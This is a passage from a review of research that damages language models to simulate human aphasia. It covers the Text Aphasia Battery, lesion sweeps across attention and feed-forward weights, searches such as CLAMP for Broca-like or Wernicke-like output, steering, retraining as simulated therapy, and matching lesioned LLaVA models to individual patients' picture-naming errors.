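Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 AphasiaBank texts in the same way, with 1,000 from healthy controls and 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia (anomic, Broca's, conduction, transcortical motor and Wernicke's). According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), only 30 speakers with Wernicke's aphasia contributed Cinderella retellings to AphasiaBank, so the 1,000 Wernicke's texts almost certainly include many by the same speakers.

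### The Text Aphasia Battery

The test itself comes from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), in which Roll, Kries and six co-authors adapted a short clinical test, the Quick Aphasia Battery, for systems that only read and write. It has four subtests of five items each:

- Connected text asks for a few sentences on a topic, such as "Tell me about your first job."
- Word comprehension asks the model to choose from six words, for example to name the animal with a mane.
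- Sentence comprehension asks yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you cut the grass with an axe?"
- Repetition asks for an exact copy of a word or sentence.

In the original scoring, the last three subtests are marked right or wrong, and symptoms are scored only in the connected text. In the sweep, Roll and colleagues checked every output for 21 symptoms, marking each as present or absent, and kept 19 of them for comparisons with people. The list comes from a scale that clinicians use to rate recorded speech, but omits most of the items that depend on hearing the speaker.

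A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, does the scoring. It receives a definition and an example of each symptom and two fully scored texts, then marks each symptom in the new text as 1 or 0. To validate it, five speech-language pathologists annotated 561 texts, 306 from people and 255 from damaged models. Two or three of them rated the same text in 82 cases, which allowed a comparison between their agreement with each other and Gemini's agreement with their majority verdict. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

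κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each report a symptom in 10 per cent of texts, they would agree on 82 per cent of texts by chance, so actual agreement on 87 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.28. With common symptoms weighted more heavily, the real clinicians' kappa was 0.286 and Gemini's was 0.255.

Gemini is therefore roughly as reliable as an expert, but the experts were not very reliable. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* attributes their low reliability to how hard it is to spot subtle features without hearing a voice or seeing gestures. Averages over thousands of noisy scores can still be informative, provided the judge doesn't consistently make the same mistake.

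### Attention and feed-forward damage

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of outputs after feed-forward damage and in 56.8 per cent after attention damage, so the two kinds of lesion were about equally harmful. Roll and colleagues were more interested in the mix of symptoms. Feed-forward damage led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases, short sentences and answers that drifted off the topic. To measure the overall difference, they compared attention and feed-forward lesions in the same model and layer at the same severity, and combined the differences in all 21 symptom rates into one distance:

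distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₁²)

Each d is the difference in one symptom's rate, in percentage points. The distance was 3.73 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.45 to 5.66. It rose to 8.05 points when the lesion deleted a whole matrix, which involves no random mask. The researchers also tried all 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into groups of three and four, and separating the feed-forward matrices from the attention matrices produced the largest distance.

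This is good evidence of a difference, but the difference is small. Raising the severity by one step changes the profile by about as much (3.68 points). Unclear meaning, which was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward damage, accounts for about half of the squared distance. When a statistical classifier was given a single lesion's profile from a model not used to train it, it correctly identified whether the lesion had hit attention or feed-forward weights about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

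Roll and colleagues also say that attention damage disproportionately impairs phonology and fluency. Their own figures fit this poorly. False starts, a fluency symptom, were about one point more common after feed-forward damage, and this was one of only two differences in single symptoms that survived correction for multiple comparisons. (The other was unclear meaning.)

Within attention, query and key damage had similar effects, as did value and output damage. This is partly because the arithmetic of attention makes the two lesions in each pair equivalent at full severity.

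The contrast could also arise because feed-forward lesions are bigger. Across the first 13 layers of Gemma, the gate matrices contain 103.5 million weights and the key matrices 3.8 million, so a lesion of the same severity removes about 27 times as many weights from the gate matrices. The researchers controlled for this in several ways. When they compared only lesions that left outputs of similar length, the distance was 3.25 points, and when they matched lesions on the total number of symptoms, it was 4.60. They also paired lesions that had changed the model's next-token probabilities by nearly the same amount, and found a median distance of 28.3 points.

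The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Each profile comes from only 20 prompts, so one more response with a symptom raises that symptom's rate by five percentage points, and two lesions to the same component might also produce very different profiles. When the researchers redrew the masks for a sample of lesions, different masks on the same component produced profiles nearly as far apart as those of different components (0.135 against 0.173, on a scale where 1 is 100 percentage points). This makes a single partial lesion hard to interpret. Plaut found the same problem in small networks, where random damage to one pathway could produce opposite deficits.

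Another control showed that the location of the deleted weights matters as well as their number. Deleting the key matrices in all 13 of those Gemma layers at once shortened the average response by about 90 per cent, while deleting the same number of weights at random left the length unchanged. The battery largely did not detect this shortening. At least one symptom appeared in 80 per cent of responses from the model without those key matrices and in 83 per cent from the randomly damaged models.

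### Early and late layers

Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Missing word endings, missing function words and short, simplified sentences were most common after damage to the very first layers. Several semantic symptoms, including unclear meaning and wrong words, peaked in the first half of the model. Sound-like errors, false starts and repeated attempts at a phrase peaked later, around 60 per cent of the way through. Damage to layers more than about 70 per cent of the way through had almost no effect on any symptom.

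Roll and colleagues found this order surprising because one might expect a system to process the form of words before their meaning. They speculate that later layers, being closer to the output, handle the details of putting a message into words. The pattern is worth following up, but the late peaks are based on little data. Phonological symptoms appeared on average in only 0.2 per cent of outputs, or roughly 225 outputs per symptom in the entire sweep. The researchers scaled each symptom to its own maximum, so a rare symptom looks as prominent on their map as a common one.

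### Instruction tuning and larger models

Instruction-tuned models had 81 per cent fewer symptoms than base models, although the proportions of the different symptoms were similar (the profiles correlated at 0.857). *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* warns that a base model may do badly on the test simply because it doesn't follow instructions, however good its language is. Some of the 81 per cent gap probably reflects this difference in following instructions, which exists before any damage, rather than greater robustness to damage.

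The researchers made smaller checks on two instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, deleting three quarters of the gate weights in an early layer cut accuracy by 52.5 points on a grammar test and 30 points on a meaning test, while similar damage to the key or up matrix had little effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, damaging any single layer they tried produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers together did. With several layers damaged at 25 per cent severity, gate damage caused repetition loops in 41 per cent of outputs, while key damage caused them in 2 per cent.

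The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage therefore seems to extend beyond the smallest models, but the depth map may not. The checks on the 7-billion-parameter model covered only a few lesions, and a map made by damaging one layer at a time would show no deficits for that model. Lesion-symptom mapping in people can likewise miss a deficit that appears only when two regions are damaged at once.

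### Comparison with people

Every symptom that Roll and colleagues looked for appeared somewhere in the damaged models, but at very different rates from those in AphasiaBank. Meaning was unclear in 45.2 per cent of the human texts and 14.4 per cent of the model outputs. Anomia appeared in 22.2 per cent of human texts and 0.3 per cent of outputs. Repetition loops were more common in the models, appearing in 43.4 per cent of outputs and 10.9 per cent of human texts. The human averages include the healthy controls, so the rates among people with aphasia are presumably higher.

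Some of the human texts are stories, while most model outputs answer questions that call for a word or a short copy. The researchers therefore also compared 3,055 AphasiaBank narratives with only the models' connected text. The table gives the average rate of the symptoms in each group, with an example of one symptom from the battery's instructions.

| Symptom group | Example | AphasiaBank narratives | Damaged models | Intact models |
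|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | "I used a fork to eat my soup." | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Syntactic | "I going store." | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | "The kite is the kite is flying." | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Phonological | "I need coffah in the morning." | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loops, stock phrases, off-topic text | "The ball, the ball, the ball" | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The last column matters most because it shows that, on average, the damaged models had hardly more symptoms than the intact ones. Nearly all of their looping and drifting was there before the damage. Many of the lesions were mild or hit late layers, where damage does little, so the averages understate the effects of severe lesions. The raw rates therefore mainly compare people with aphasia to small language models writing as they normally do. They show that a typical small lesion doesn't give a model an aphasic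 profile, but they don't rule out that severe damage could.

Symptoms also cluster in people. Roll and colleagues counted two symptoms as linked if their correlation exceeded 0.2. Of the 171 possible pairs among 19 symptoms, they found 33 linked in the 306 human texts that clinicians had annotated for the validation study, and three in the 255 model texts. They also applied a rule that recognises classical syndromes from combinations of symptoms, which matched 50 of the human texts and none of the model texts, a difference far too large to be chance.

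Because clinicians scored these texts, Gemini's mistakes cannot explain the result. But the 255 model texts came from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with 10 to 40 per cent damage, not from the 2026 sweep. Symptoms that seldom occur have few chances to occur together, so the same comparison with severely damaged models would be more convincing.

The average profile after key damage was still similar to that of people with anomic aphasia, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same shape. This was the only match with a diagnosis that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the profile was also similar to that of healthy controls, at 0.70, so little can be learned about anomia from the match. Roll and colleagues think partial similarities like these explain why other studies, which select lesions for their resemblance to a syndrome, report more success.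 They conclude that human syndromes depend heavily on how the brain learns and processes language, and don't follow from just any disruption of a language system.

### Repetition loops and greedy decoding

Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely token, encourages loops. Once a phrase has occurred twice, a third occurrence becomes more likely, and the model cannot escape by picking a less likely token. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that damage and greedy decoding each increase looping, and that the two together increase it far more. They pruned a Llama model, removing parts to reduce the computation it needs, and then briefly retrained it. The intact model looped in 5.9 per cent of texts when it picked tokens at random from the more likely ones, and in 26.6 per cent with greedy decoding. The pruned models looped in 12 to 15 per cent and about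 63 per cent, respectively.

The small size of the models in the sweep probably made the looping worse. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that looping became less severe as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, although it has returned in models that reason at length. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also uses greedy decoding but penalizes repeated tokens, because base models otherwise loop even without damage.

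Roll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tested how much their results depend on it. They ran Gemma with 25 combinations of randomness and repetition penalty, and gate damage caused more off-topic answers than key damage in 24 of them. Leaving loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers out of the main analysis reduced the distance between attention and feed-forward profiles only from 3.73 to 3.20, so the contrast does not depend on loops alone. But when they switched from greedy decoding to random sampling with a penalty, the profile for key damage had almost no similarity to the greedy version (a cosine of 0.07), while the gate and up profiles stayed fairly similar (0.68 and 0.67).

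The comparison with people is less robust. The pattern of which symptoms occur together correlated at 0.37 between people and models under greedy decoding, and at 0.66 when the researchers removed the looping outputs. With random sampling the correlation fell to 0.04, so it is hard to say whether the patterns are alike. It is also uncertain whether models loop more than people do. When the researchers allowed for the small number of models and AphasiaBank collections, the differences in loops, stock phrases and off-topic text were no longer statistically reliable. People still had reliably more semantic, syntactic, fluency and phonological symptoms.

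### The automatic judge

A different judge might have produced different profiles. Roll and colleagues had a second model, Gemma 4, rescore 300 outputs for ten symptoms. Its marks matched Gemini's 93.6 per cent of the time (kappa 0.455), and its scores showed a gap of about the same size between key and feed-forward damage. But different symptoms made up the gap in each model's scores, and the two patterns of differences pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.38). A Qwen model's marks matched Gemini's hardly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.026).

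Simple counts that need no judge, such as the share of repeated words, also distinguished attention damage from feed-forward damage. The finding that the two kinds of damage differ is therefore fairly secure, but claims about particular symptoms depend on Gemini's judgments.

Whichever judge is used, the battery has no category for failures that only a machine makes, so a stuck loop counts as perseveration, the clinical term for inappropriate repetition. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* puts stray brackets, formulaic repetitions and similar output in a separate class, "model scrambles". Conversely, the battery may miss anomia in a model. A person who cannot find a word may hesitate, say "uh" or complain about it, and the transcript records this. A model has to produce some token at every step and has learnt mostly from written text, so losing a word may leave no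 visible trace. The near-absence of anomia in the models could partly reflect this difference between speech and writing.

One of the researchers' checks needs neither the judge nor the decoding rule, because the model generates no text. They gave Gemma 50 AphasiaBank productions by people with aphasia and 50 by healthy controls, and measured the probability it assigned to each token. The intact model assigned higher probabilities to the controls' language. Deleting the key or gate matrix in one middle layer raised the probabilities for both groups but left the gap between them almost unchanged, at about half a standard deviation. Neither lesion therefore shifted the model toward aphasic speech in particular, though the check covered only two lesions in one small model.

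## Searches for damage that produces Broca-like or Wernicke-like speech

Roll and colleagues damaged their models part by part and recorded the effects. Other researchers have started from a syndrome and looked for a lesion that would produce it, and they usually report finding one. Chengcheng Wang's group, in Hong Kong, compared a damaged model with Mandarin-speaking patients. Yifan Wang's group, in Manchester, ran the OLMoE experiments mentioned earlier. Jixing Li worked with both groups. A third group published the largest search in October 2026 and tested Chengcheng Wang's method alongside its own.

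The results of all this work depend heavily on how researchers decide that a damaged model's text resembles a patient's. Damaged models often fail in ways that people never do, such as printing rows of brackets. If the only possible results of a measure are types of aphasia, even that output will be classified as one of them.

### Matching models to patients by their words

Chengcheng Wang's group had VisualCLA, a Chinese language model that accepts images, describe "Cookie Theft", a drawing from a standard aphasia test. In an early study, *Functional specificity in multimodal large language models and the human brain* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), they switched off whole layers or attention heads. Models with many disabled layers resembled several types of aphasia, while models with many disabled heads resembled only motor aphasia, roughly the same as Broca's.

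Chengcheng Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, then targeted individual weights. The text part of the model has 224 weight matrices, seven in each of its 32 layers. The researchers trained the model briefly on healthy people's descriptions of the picture and measured how strongly the training pushed on each weight. In each matrix, they set to zero the 1 per cent of weights with the strongest push, which they took to be the most influential.

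Two measures scored how closely the damaged model's descriptions matched those of 16 people with Broca's aphasia, 11 with Wernicke's and 24 with global aphasia. BLEU-1 is essentially the share of the model's words that also appear in the patient's description. BERTScore uses a second language model to give credit for words with similar meanings.

By these measures, damage in 16 of the matrices matched Broca's aphasia, damage in five matched Wernicke's, and damage in three matched global aphasia. Chengcheng Wang and Li conclude that Broca's aphasia is the hardest of the three to reproduce, because it takes damage to more of the model. That follows only if the 16 matrices produce the effect together, since Broca's aphasia would be the easiest to produce if damage to any one of them were enough. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, the October 2026 study, describes damaging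 the matched matrices together, which supports their conclusion. *Emergent modularity in large language models*, a 2025 preprint from the same group, adds that conduction aphasia was also fairly easy to simulate and anomic aphasia was harder.

The match with global aphasia shows what is wrong with the method. People with global aphasia say very little, whereas the model with the corresponding damage printed random symbols such as "t-000}", probably because it had lost the weights it needs to write Chinese characters. Those symbols share almost nothing with any person's description of a picture, but they were matched to global aphasia because the method required every output to be assigned to some group.

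The differences between groups were also small. Disabling single layers gave average BLEU-1 scores of 0.09 against the Wernicke's descriptions, 0.08 against the global ones and 0.06 against the Broca's ones. Disabling single heads also made the output most like Wernicke's aphasia, although in the 2024 experiment disabling many heads made it resemble motor aphasia. The patients and the number of heads differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little reason to link attention heads with either type.

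### Damaging the experts that matter for grammar or meaning

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Yifan Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose which parts of OLMoE to damage based on what each part does. They replaced the weights of one of the model's 1,024 experts with random values, tested the model, restored the expert and repeated this with the next.

The grammar test had 26,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model was right if it gave the grammatical one the higher average probability. The meaning test had 17,824 pairs of sentences, and its score was the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how similar the sentences in each pair were. The intact model scored 75.4 per cent on grammar and 0.569 on meaning.

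The researchers first damaged experts one at a time. Damage to 1,020 of the 1,024 experts lowered the grammar score, and damage to 551 lowered the meaning score, though most effects were tiny. One expert in the first layer had the largest effect on both tests. Damaging it reduced the grammar score to 71.8 per cent and the meaning score to 0.447. Four experts were among the 15 most important for each test, and the researchers left them out of the larger lesions to keep the two kinds of damage distinct.

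They then damaged the experts in order of importance. Damaging the top 10 per cent of the experts whose loss harmed meaning, about 55 experts, reduced the meaning score to 0.107. Damaging the top 10 per cent of those whose loss harmed grammar, about 100 experts, reduced the grammar score to 57.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

The researchers gave one model a 20 per cent meaning lesion and another a 10 per cent grammar lesion, which are about the same size, and asked each how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The model with the meaning lesion produced an offer to explain "the process of a process", and the one with the grammar lesion produced text about a "classic classic classic classic classic" sandwich. Asked the same question, a patient with Wernicke's aphasia had said "she gets breasted food", and one with Broca's aphasia had said "The the bread. Jams. Peanut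 butter."

The first comparison is reasonable, but the second is weak. The patient repeats words while naming the ingredients one at a time, whereas the model is stuck in a loop. Yifan Wang and colleagues' only evidence of a resemblance to patients is a few examples. They report the effect of each lesion only on the test they used to choose it. To show a double dissociation, they would also need the grammar score after the meaning lesion and the meaning score after the grammar lesion.

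### Choosing targets with patients' speech

In their 2026 study, Yifan Wang and colleagues used patients' speech to choose which parts of the model to damage. They trained one copy on transcripts of Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts of Wernicke's. At every training step, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error changes as the weight changes. The size of this product estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They scored each expert by summing the products over all its weights and all training steps.

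The researchers then went back to the original model and damaged the highest-scoring 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 per cent of its experts (at most about 20). They did the same to units in OLMo, a comparable model that has ordinary feed-forward layers instead of experts. For comparison, they damaged equal numbers of randomly chosen experts or units. They scored every model with the text version of the Western Aphasia Battery.

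The intact models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, just above the 93.8 cut-off. All the lesions lowered the score. Larger lesions lowered it more, and targeted lesions lowered it much more than random ones. In OLMoE, the Wernicke's lesion lowered the score more than the Broca's lesion of the same size, while in OLMo the two lesions produced about the same low score.

The random control shows that the chosen parts matter to the model, but not that they matter for Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia in particular. A model needs many of the same parts to imitate a patient as to write any English, so damaging them would impair it regardless of which transcripts were used to choose them. A more informative control would damage the same number of parts, ranked by training on healthy people's speech.

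The total score, the Aphasia Quotient, is also the wrong measure for telling the types apart, because it measures overall severity. Clinicians distinguish them by the pattern of scores across the battery's parts, such as poor speech with fairly good comprehension. The study again relies on examples to show this pattern. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with the Broca's lesion answered "Yes", and OLMo with the Wernicke's lesion answered "You are not an AI model." A one-word answer can't show whether grammar is impaired. The researchers trained a classifier on speech from 11 people to tell the two types apart, but they applied it to the copies they had trained to imitate patients, not to the damaged models.

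Yifan Wang and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models give a clearer link between damage and symptoms than ordinary models do. They ablated each expert or unit and measured the effect on different kinds of grammar. In OLMo, an ordinary model, the units linked to Broca's and to Wernicke's aphasia had nearly the same profiles of effects, while in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the profiles were more distinct. Routing could account for part of the difference, because a damaged expert affects only the tokens routed to it, whereas a damaged unit in an ordinary layer can affect every token. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility but don't separate it from real specialisation.

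### Retraining as simulated therapy

Chang and Lambon Ralph had already retrained small damaged networks to imitate recovery, and Yifan Wang and colleagues tried the same with OLMoE. They froze the damaged experts so that these could not relearn, and trained the rest of the model on everyday English conversations. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 70 per cent of the items from the relevant test and scored it on the other 30 per cent.

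| Model | Grammar (accuracy) | Meaning (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.4% | 0.569 |
| Damaged | 57.4% | 0.089 |
| Retrained on a quarter of the conversations | 63.0% | 0.098 |
| Retrained on all the conversations | 65.4% | 0.210 |
| Retrained on items from the test | 98.9% | 0.619 |

Retraining on the conversations restored about 44 per cent of the lost grammar score and 25 per cent of the lost meaning score. The researchers report a recovery of over 40 per cent, which is true only of grammar. After retraining on either the conversations or the test items, the remaining experts clearly performed some of the functions of the lost ones.

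The last row is harder to interpret as recovery because both scores are higher than before the damage. The model learnt to do the test by practising on items that covered the same 26 kinds of grammatical contrast as the items used to score it. The study reports no comparison with an intact copy retrained on the same material, which would have shown how much of each gain was due to practice.

The analogy with therapy is also loose because retraining used thousands of correct examples to change every surviving weight in the model, while a speech therapist has a few hours a week with a patient. The patient's brain also changes without therapy in the months after a stroke. The experiment shows that the undamaged part of OLMoE has some capacity to compensate for the damage. Using the model to choose between treatments, as the researchers hope to do, would require evidence that a treatment that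 works better on the model also works better on patients.

### Telling aphasia from gibberish

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes an initial search guided by a classifier with only two categories, aphasic and normal. The search selected three attention heads in a Llama 2 model. With those heads ablated and repeated words penalised, the model was prompted for the story of Cinderella and produced a request for more information about "your company".

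They therefore trained a new classifier with five categories: normal speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, and "model scrambles", meaning failures that only a machine makes. Conduction and anomic aphasia share a category because they differ mainly in the ability to repeat what someone else says, which storytelling doesn't test. They trained the classifier on 2,584 AphasiaBank transcripts, in which people retell Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and on 259 scrambles from damaged models.

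To collect the scrambles, a language model searched damaged models' output for stray brackets, repeated tokens, loops of word fragments, repeated sentences, and stock phrases such as apologies for being an AI. It was instructed to ignore repetition that could be human hesitation, as in "I I I just couldn't remember". A linguist and a clinician then reviewed what it flagged.

The classifier combines a text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers, with 14 simple measurements such as sentence length. Some of these measurements are crude. One estimates the number of adverbs by counting words ending in "-ly", but 73 per cent of those words in the sandwich transcripts are "jelly". The classifier still identified 83 per cent of the texts correctly in a test that excluded duplicates. It recognised 254 of 255 scrambles but only 42 of 92 Wernicke's transcripts, and it mistook most of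 the others for conduction or anomic aphasia. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because about nine in ten of the human test transcripts came from speakers who also appeared in the training data.

The classifier did much worse on new kinds of machine failure. Two experts labelled 181 answers from models that the researchers had steered toward Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, an experiment described below. At least one expert called 52 of these answers scrambles. The classifier identified only 16 of the 52 and labelled 30 as Broca's aphasia. A language model acting as judge identified only two, and it labelled 111 of the 181 answers as Wernicke's aphasia. Studies that rely on such a judge to find aphasia in damaged models may therefore be unreliable.

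The experts found the distinction difficult. They agreed on 80 per cent of the steered answers they labelled, and most of their disagreements about type involved scrambles. One expert labelled 50 of the 181 answers as scrambles, and the other labelled 24. In 18 cases, one chose scramble and the other chose Broca's aphasia. Broca's aphasia and severe damage to a model both typically produce short, broken phrases, so a transcript alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

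### Searching for sets of attention heads

With the classifier in place, the researchers searched for heads to ablate. They call the method CLAMP, and it has three steps:

1. Ablate each head on its own by setting its output to zero, have the model tell the story, and record the probability that the classifier gives to the target, such as Broca's aphasia. Rank the heads by this probability.
2. Ablate the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until the probability rises above 0.5.
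3. Put heads back as long as the probability stays above 0.5, which removes any that the lesion doesn't need.

For the Cinderella task, the damaged model also had to answer that it knew the story, unless the intact model had answered that it did not. This requirement was meant to exclude lesions that had only removed knowledge of the story.

The researchers tested the method on seven models with two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and aphasia of any type), a total of 42 settings. They also re-ran Chengcheng Wang's method and two hybrids. The table shows the number of settings in which each search reached its target, according to the classifier.

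| What the search damages | What guides it | Any aphasia (of 14) | Broca's (of 14) | Wernicke's (of 14) | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential weights | Similarity to patients' words | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attention heads | Similarity to patients' words | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Influential weights | The classifier | 11 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| Attention heads | The classifier | 14 | 11 | 13 | 38 |

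The first row is Chengcheng Wang's method, which the researchers ran in only 36 of the settings, and the last is CLAMP. Changing the guide made far more difference than changing the target of the damage. This is expected because the classifier that guided the searches in the last two rows also decided which searches had succeeded. The 38 to 2 result therefore overstates how much better CLAMP is at producing aphasia.

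However, the older method reached its intended aphasia type in only 15 of 48 attempts, by its own measure. The classifier scored 47 of the resulting answers and labeled 35 of them as scrambles. One lesion that the method's measure counted as Wernicke's aphasia made the model print "THEFORTWE" over and over. The same measure also classified an undamaged model's story as Broca's aphasia.

The researchers also ran CLAMP on four newer models, and it succeeded in 54 of 66 settings overall. The lesions ranged from one head to 578. Ablating 101 of the 1,600 heads in the larger Llama 2 model reduced its Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." In another model, the answer that counted as Broca's aphasia was "You have to ask for it!", which is a complete, grammatical sentence.

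Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the lesioned models' answers, which is good evidence that it wasn't just accepting gibberish. The researchers also used a text encoder that had never seen their labels to find the ten texts most similar to each Cinderella story, with less encouraging results. For models lesioned toward Broca's aphasia, 53 per cent of these neighbours were scrambled texts and 33 per cent were transcripts of Broca's aphasia. The researchers point out that the encoder may group all short, broken text together, whatever its source.

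The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also had many heads in common. In the 13 cases where one model had both lesions for the same task, a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. The pairs shared 517 heads in total, compared with about 165 expected by chance. The overlap begins at the first step of the search, because when the loss of a head made a story more Broca-like, it nearly always made the story more Wernicke-like too. The median correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.93.

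### Whether the type carries over

Broca's aphasia affects a person's speech whatever the topic, so the researchers also tested each damaged model on the other storytelling task and the five open questions of the Text Aphasia Battery. The models lesioned to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia gave 184 answers long enough to score, and only one showed the intended type.

The damage did carry over to other tasks. Across all the lesions, the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions fell from 8.5 to 4. The Llama 2 models fell from about 70 per cent to roughly chance on multiple-choice questions about world history. Comprehension should be relatively spared in Broca's aphasia, but six of the 15 successful Broca's lesions left the model unable to answer any of the short questions. These models lost much more than grammar, and each resembled a patient in only one answer.

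Steering gave a different result. The researchers had each model read the AphasiaBank transcripts as if it had written them, recorded its internal activity, and calculated

direction = average activity for Broca's transcripts − average activity for healthy transcripts

They did the same for Wernicke's aphasia. They then added one direction to an undamaged model's activity at a single layer as it generated text, using one task to choose the layer and the strength. On other prompts, the classifier labeled 67 of 153 answers as the intended type, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same seven models.

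The experts' labels support this. On the new prompts, at least one expert identified Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered toward it and 13 of 77 steered toward Wernicke's. They identified Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of 77 answers steered toward it and 9 of 76 steered toward Broca's. Steering also made the models' output incoherent fairly often. Across all prompts, at least one expert labeled 37 of the 90 answers steered toward Broca's as scrambled.

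The difference most likely comes from the amount of data behind each method. Each steering direction averages over dozens or hundreds of transcripts, so it mostly keeps what the patients have in common, while each lesion is fitted to one answer to one prompt. But steering is a poor model of brain damage. It removes nothing, and its success shows only that the models represent what aphasic transcripts look like, not that any part of the model does the job the patient's damaged tissue used to do.

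The Broca's and Wernicke's directions were also very similar, with cosines between 0.79 and 0.90, so they mostly encode aphasia in general. When the researchers removed the shared part, the rest of the Wernicke's direction could still push every model's answer into the Wernicke's category on both tasks. The rest of the Broca's direction could push answers into the Broca's category in 15 of 22 cases.

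Finally, the researchers tried to reverse each lesion by removing the direction for its target from the damaged model's activity. In 53 of 54 cases, the answer no longer counted as the intended type. This is not strong evidence that the lesions worked through those directions, because removing a random direction had the same effect in 50 or 51 of the 54 cases. The search stops as soon as the probability passes 0.5 and then prunes the lesion back toward that threshold, so almost any disturbance can push the answer below it. After the targeted direction was removed, 52 of the 53 answers were scrambles, and none of more than 7,000 attempts with targeted or random directions brought back the original answer.

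### Why the searches and the sweep can both be right

Roll and colleagues found that damaged models' symptoms differ greatly from patients', while the searches found Broca-like and Wernicke-like output in most of the models tested. These results are compatible. The sweep shows what damage usually does, while a search reports the most patient-like result among hundreds or thousands of candidates, so it can reliably find an outcome that is very rare in the sweep.

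The main sweep's lesions were also more localized. Each one affected a single matrix in a single layer, whereas a typical CLAMP lesion in the seven older models removed 33 heads, often from many layers. The sweep could therefore have missed effects that only widespread damage produces, as its checks on a larger model suggest.

The two approaches also use different standards of resemblance. The classifier counts a single answer as a match if it looks more like Broca's aphasia than like the alternatives. Roll and colleagues also checked whether symptoms appeared in the right mix and combinations across many answers.

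The October 2026 study ran a similar test by giving its damaged models new prompts, and its results agree with the sweep. The models had general language problems but almost never the intended syndrome. Researchers can therefore find damage that makes a model produce a Broca-like answer, but so far they have found none that causes Broca's aphasia.

A search that scored each candidate on several prompts might do better. In the closest experiment so far, researchers combined the heads from a model's Cinderella lesion with those from its sandwich lesion. One of the nine combinations they tried made both answers aphasic, though the target in that case was aphasia of any type. It removed 23 of the 128 heads in a one-billion-parameter model.

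## Damaged models matched to individual patients and their brain lesions

People with the same type of aphasia can make very different mistakes, so a model that resembles "Broca's aphasia" may not resemble any actual patient. A group at the University of South Carolina has therefore tried to match damaged models to individual patients. They use picture naming, which clinicians already score in detail. In several studies from 2026, they asked whether a damaged model makes the same mix of errors as a patient, whether it has trouble with the same pictures, and whether its errors correspond to damage in the same parts of the brain.

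All the studies damage LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images. One part converts the picture into a form that the other part, the language model Vicuna, can use to name the object. The researchers damage only Vicuna. This fits the many people with aphasia who can recognise an object but cannot name it.

### Three settings for the damage

In each run, the researchers choose which of Vicuna's 40 layers to damage, what share of its 5,120 units to damage, and how strong the noise is. Damaging a unit alters the weights tied to it in all of the layer's attention and feed-forward matrices. The noise changes each of these weights by a random proportion of its size. In the two largest studies, the standard deviation of that proportion, σ, ranges from 1.1 to 2.0, which is large enough to reverse the sign of many weights. The noise also increases the weights' root-mean-square size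 by a factor of √(1 + σ²), which is between 1.5 and 2.2 here. This damage is rather different from that in Dell's naming model, which weakens connections.

The researchers tested 4,000 settings, combining 40 layers, ten shares of units (from 10 to 100 per cent) and ten noise levels. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, for a total of 200,000 runs, and the model named the whole set of pictures in each run. The seed determines which units the noise hits and how much each weight changes, so runs that differ only in their seed have the same amount of damage in the same layer, but distributed differently.

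### The mixture of errors

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared these runs with the Philadelphia Naming Test results of 278 stroke survivors. The intact model named 158 of the test's 175 pictures correctly. The researchers left out the other 17 and scaled the model's counts back up to 175. A classifier trained on 3,160 expert-labelled responses sorted the model's answers into the test's seven categories and agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time.

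The researchers counted a category as matched if the model's count was within two standard deviations of the patient's. They calculated the standard deviation from the variation between sessions in 156 people who had taken the test twice. At least one of the 200,000 runs matched at least six of the seven categories for 272 of the 278 patients (97.8 per cent), and all seven for 221 patients (79.5 per cent).

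The allowance is sensible in principle but generous for the less common errors. It is about 16 responses for correct answers and 23 for neologisms (invented words). The average patient produced only 14 neologisms, so a run with none would usually match in that category. The seven counts also have to add up to 175, so only six can vary freely.

The table compares the average patient with the average of all runs. The model's figures come from a separate re-analysis that included every picture, and the examples are errors the damaged model made.

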